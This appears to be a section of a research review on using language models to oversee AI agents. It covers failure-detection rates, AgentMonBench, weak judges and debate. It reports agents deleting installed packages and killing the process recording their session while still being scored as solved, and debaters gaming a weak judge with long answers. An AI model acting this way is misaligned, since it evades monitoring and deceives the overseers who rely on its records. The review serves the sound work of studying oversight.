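| Episodes | Judge | Failures caught | Correct runs flagged | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 69.9 | 67.5 |
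| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 42.8 | 67.5 |
| Terminal tasks | GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| Terminal tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 51% | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Biology data analysis | GPT-5.5 | 79% | 11% | 80.0 | 54.3 |
| Biology data analysis | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0% | 73.3 | 54.3 |

The team concludes that overseers detect failures far more reliably in terminal tasks than in software repair. Most of that difference comes from the base rates, since 75% of the terminal episodes failed, compared with 51% of the software ones. In both domains, the best score is less than 3 points above the score from flagging every episode. The overseers did much better on the biology episodes, which are also the shortest, at about 10 steps compared with around 30. Failures may therefore be harder to detect in longer episodes, although there were only 102 biology episodes and their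 subject also differs.

Finding the first mistake was harder. The best model located the exact step in 26.8% of failed software episodes and 32.3% of failed terminal ones. Reading only the end of an episode would rarely help, because the final step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal episodes.

Models also disagree about the reasons for a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed 150 failed episodes and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault and, if it was the agent, what kind of error it had made. They differed on at least one of these points in 74 episodes, even though they had the same written instructions and records.

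Training can improve an overseer. TRAVERSE trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labeled episodes. When Scout chose among attempts on Terminal-Bench, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Most of Scout's training episodes were terminal tasks, so familiarity with such tasks probably accounts for part of its advantage. Its lead over the best general-purpose model was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, at 78.0% to 77.4%.

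### Harm in runs that passed

The same team looked for unsafe actions in all 2,518 episodes, including those scored as solved, and found 65. Three-quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. One agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment. Another killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

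The count of 65 includes failed runs as well as solved ones, so it doesn't show how often a passing run does harm. Language models decided which actions were unsafe, and they disagreed more on this than on the other questions. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a simple filter is a poor defense. The team tested its six judges on finding mistakes, not unsafe actions, so it didn't measure how well they catch harm in a passing run.

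### Which decisions to check

An overseer with limited time also has to know what to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called AgentMonBench. A model must pick out the decisions in a software project that a user should check, and cite the evidence for each. The test has three parts, with 100 examples each.

In SpecGAP, Sun and colleagues removed requirements from a project's documentation, and the model had to identify which behaviors in the code were no longer documented. In SilentSwap, a language model changed five documented behaviors in each project. For example, a program that scores answers by exact match might now accept any answer with a similar meaning. Each change had to pass the project's existing tests, and a new test for that behavior had to pass before the change and fail after it. The experimenters therefore knew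 what was wrong in code that appeared to work.

With ordinary access to the code, eight models scored between 0.17 and 0.51 out of 1 on locating SilentSwap's changes. Sun and colleagues then wrote a program that groups related pieces of code, links them, and shows the model the parts relevant to the documentation. With this program, every model improved, and scores ranged between 0.23 and 0.61. Two other language models assigned these scores, but a separate measure based on matching lines of code also improved for every model.

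The first two parts contain no agent episodes. The third, FeedbackTrace, uses real sessions between people and coding agents. The overseer sees each session up to the point where the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup, and must identify that decision. With the plain record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three models that Sun and colleagues examined further, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest.

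User objections are realistic but incomplete labels. People object only to decisions they notice, so the labels leave out the hidden problems that an overseer is most needed to catch.

### Weak judges and strong models

Several of these overseers were weaker than the agents they judged, and *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studied that gap directly. Its judge answers small factual questions about the record of an episode, and a logic solver combines the answers to decide whether the episode was acceptable. Suppose a user wants a trip to Paris for under $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The judge extracts the dates and prices, and the solver finds that the trip meets the budget but breaks the date rule.

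One paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with over 90% accuracy. The tasks came from existing benchmarks, but the labels came from a vote among three leading models, each of which judged every episode three times. The score therefore measures agreement with stronger judges that read the same record. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge being tested and one of the three voters, so mistakes shared by its judgments and the labels could raise its score.

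Debate is another way to help a weak judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer and a second copy of that model agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and nobody responds.

The experiments involve no agents. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from existing collections, each answered in a single response. Tests or stored solutions determine whether an answer is labeled correct, though a language model wrote the programming tests. A judge's score is the average of two F1 values, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, so a judge gains little by approving everything.

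| Debater | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
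| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, though the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge, for example, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

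Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it comes from only five pairings. It may also work differently for agents. A critic that points to one suspicious step out of a hundred could save the judge a long search, but the judge may be unable to check the claim without access to the environment.

Models trained through debate may also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the debaters, early critics won by writing at length because the judge favored long answers. The researchers expect debaters to learn such exploits unless the rules restrict them.

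### The experiment nobody has run

There appears to be no published experiment that tests debate, critique, sandwiching or weak-to-strong oversight on episodes from generated agent environments. Each existing study has some of the pieces:

| Study | Tasks | Agent episodes | Labels | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Generated | Yes | People | A program and a model |
| Shi and colleagues | Adapted from benchmarks | Yes | People, programs, a vote of models | Judges with and without tools |
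| Sheshanarayana and Goli | Existing, partly generated | Yes | The benchmarks' labels | Full and partial records |
| Kwok and colleagues | Existing | Yes | The benchmarks' checks | Ways of scoring attempts |
| *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* | Existing | Yes | People and the benchmarks' outcomes | Six models and a trained overseer |
| Sun and colleagues | Altered projects and real sessions | In one part of three | Planted changes, user objections | Plain and organized evidence |
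| Zhou and colleagues | Existing | Yes | A vote of models | Direct judgment and a logic solver |
| Elasky and colleagues | Existing | No | Tests and stored answers | Debate and consultancy |

All eight studies test language models as overseers. People supply labels, but no study measures how well a person judges an agent's episode, or whether an assistant helps, which is the question sandwiching was designed to answer. The studies also don't compare honest successes with apparent successes on the same generated tasks.

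OpenComputer would be a practical place to start, because Wei and colleagues are releasing the tasks, checking programs and software for running agents. At GPT-5.4's success rate, two attempts at each of the 1,000 tasks would produce about 630 failures, though some would be too obvious to be useful. Researchers could give the same episodes to a judge with only screenshots, a judge with a critic, and a judge with access to the files.

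They would also need a larger audit of the labels. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a suitable format. Experts reviewed ten generated episodes from each of 16 application areas and counted the program's false acceptances and false rejections separately. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the error rate in any one area, but all 160 would show whether the program is generally too strict or too lenient.
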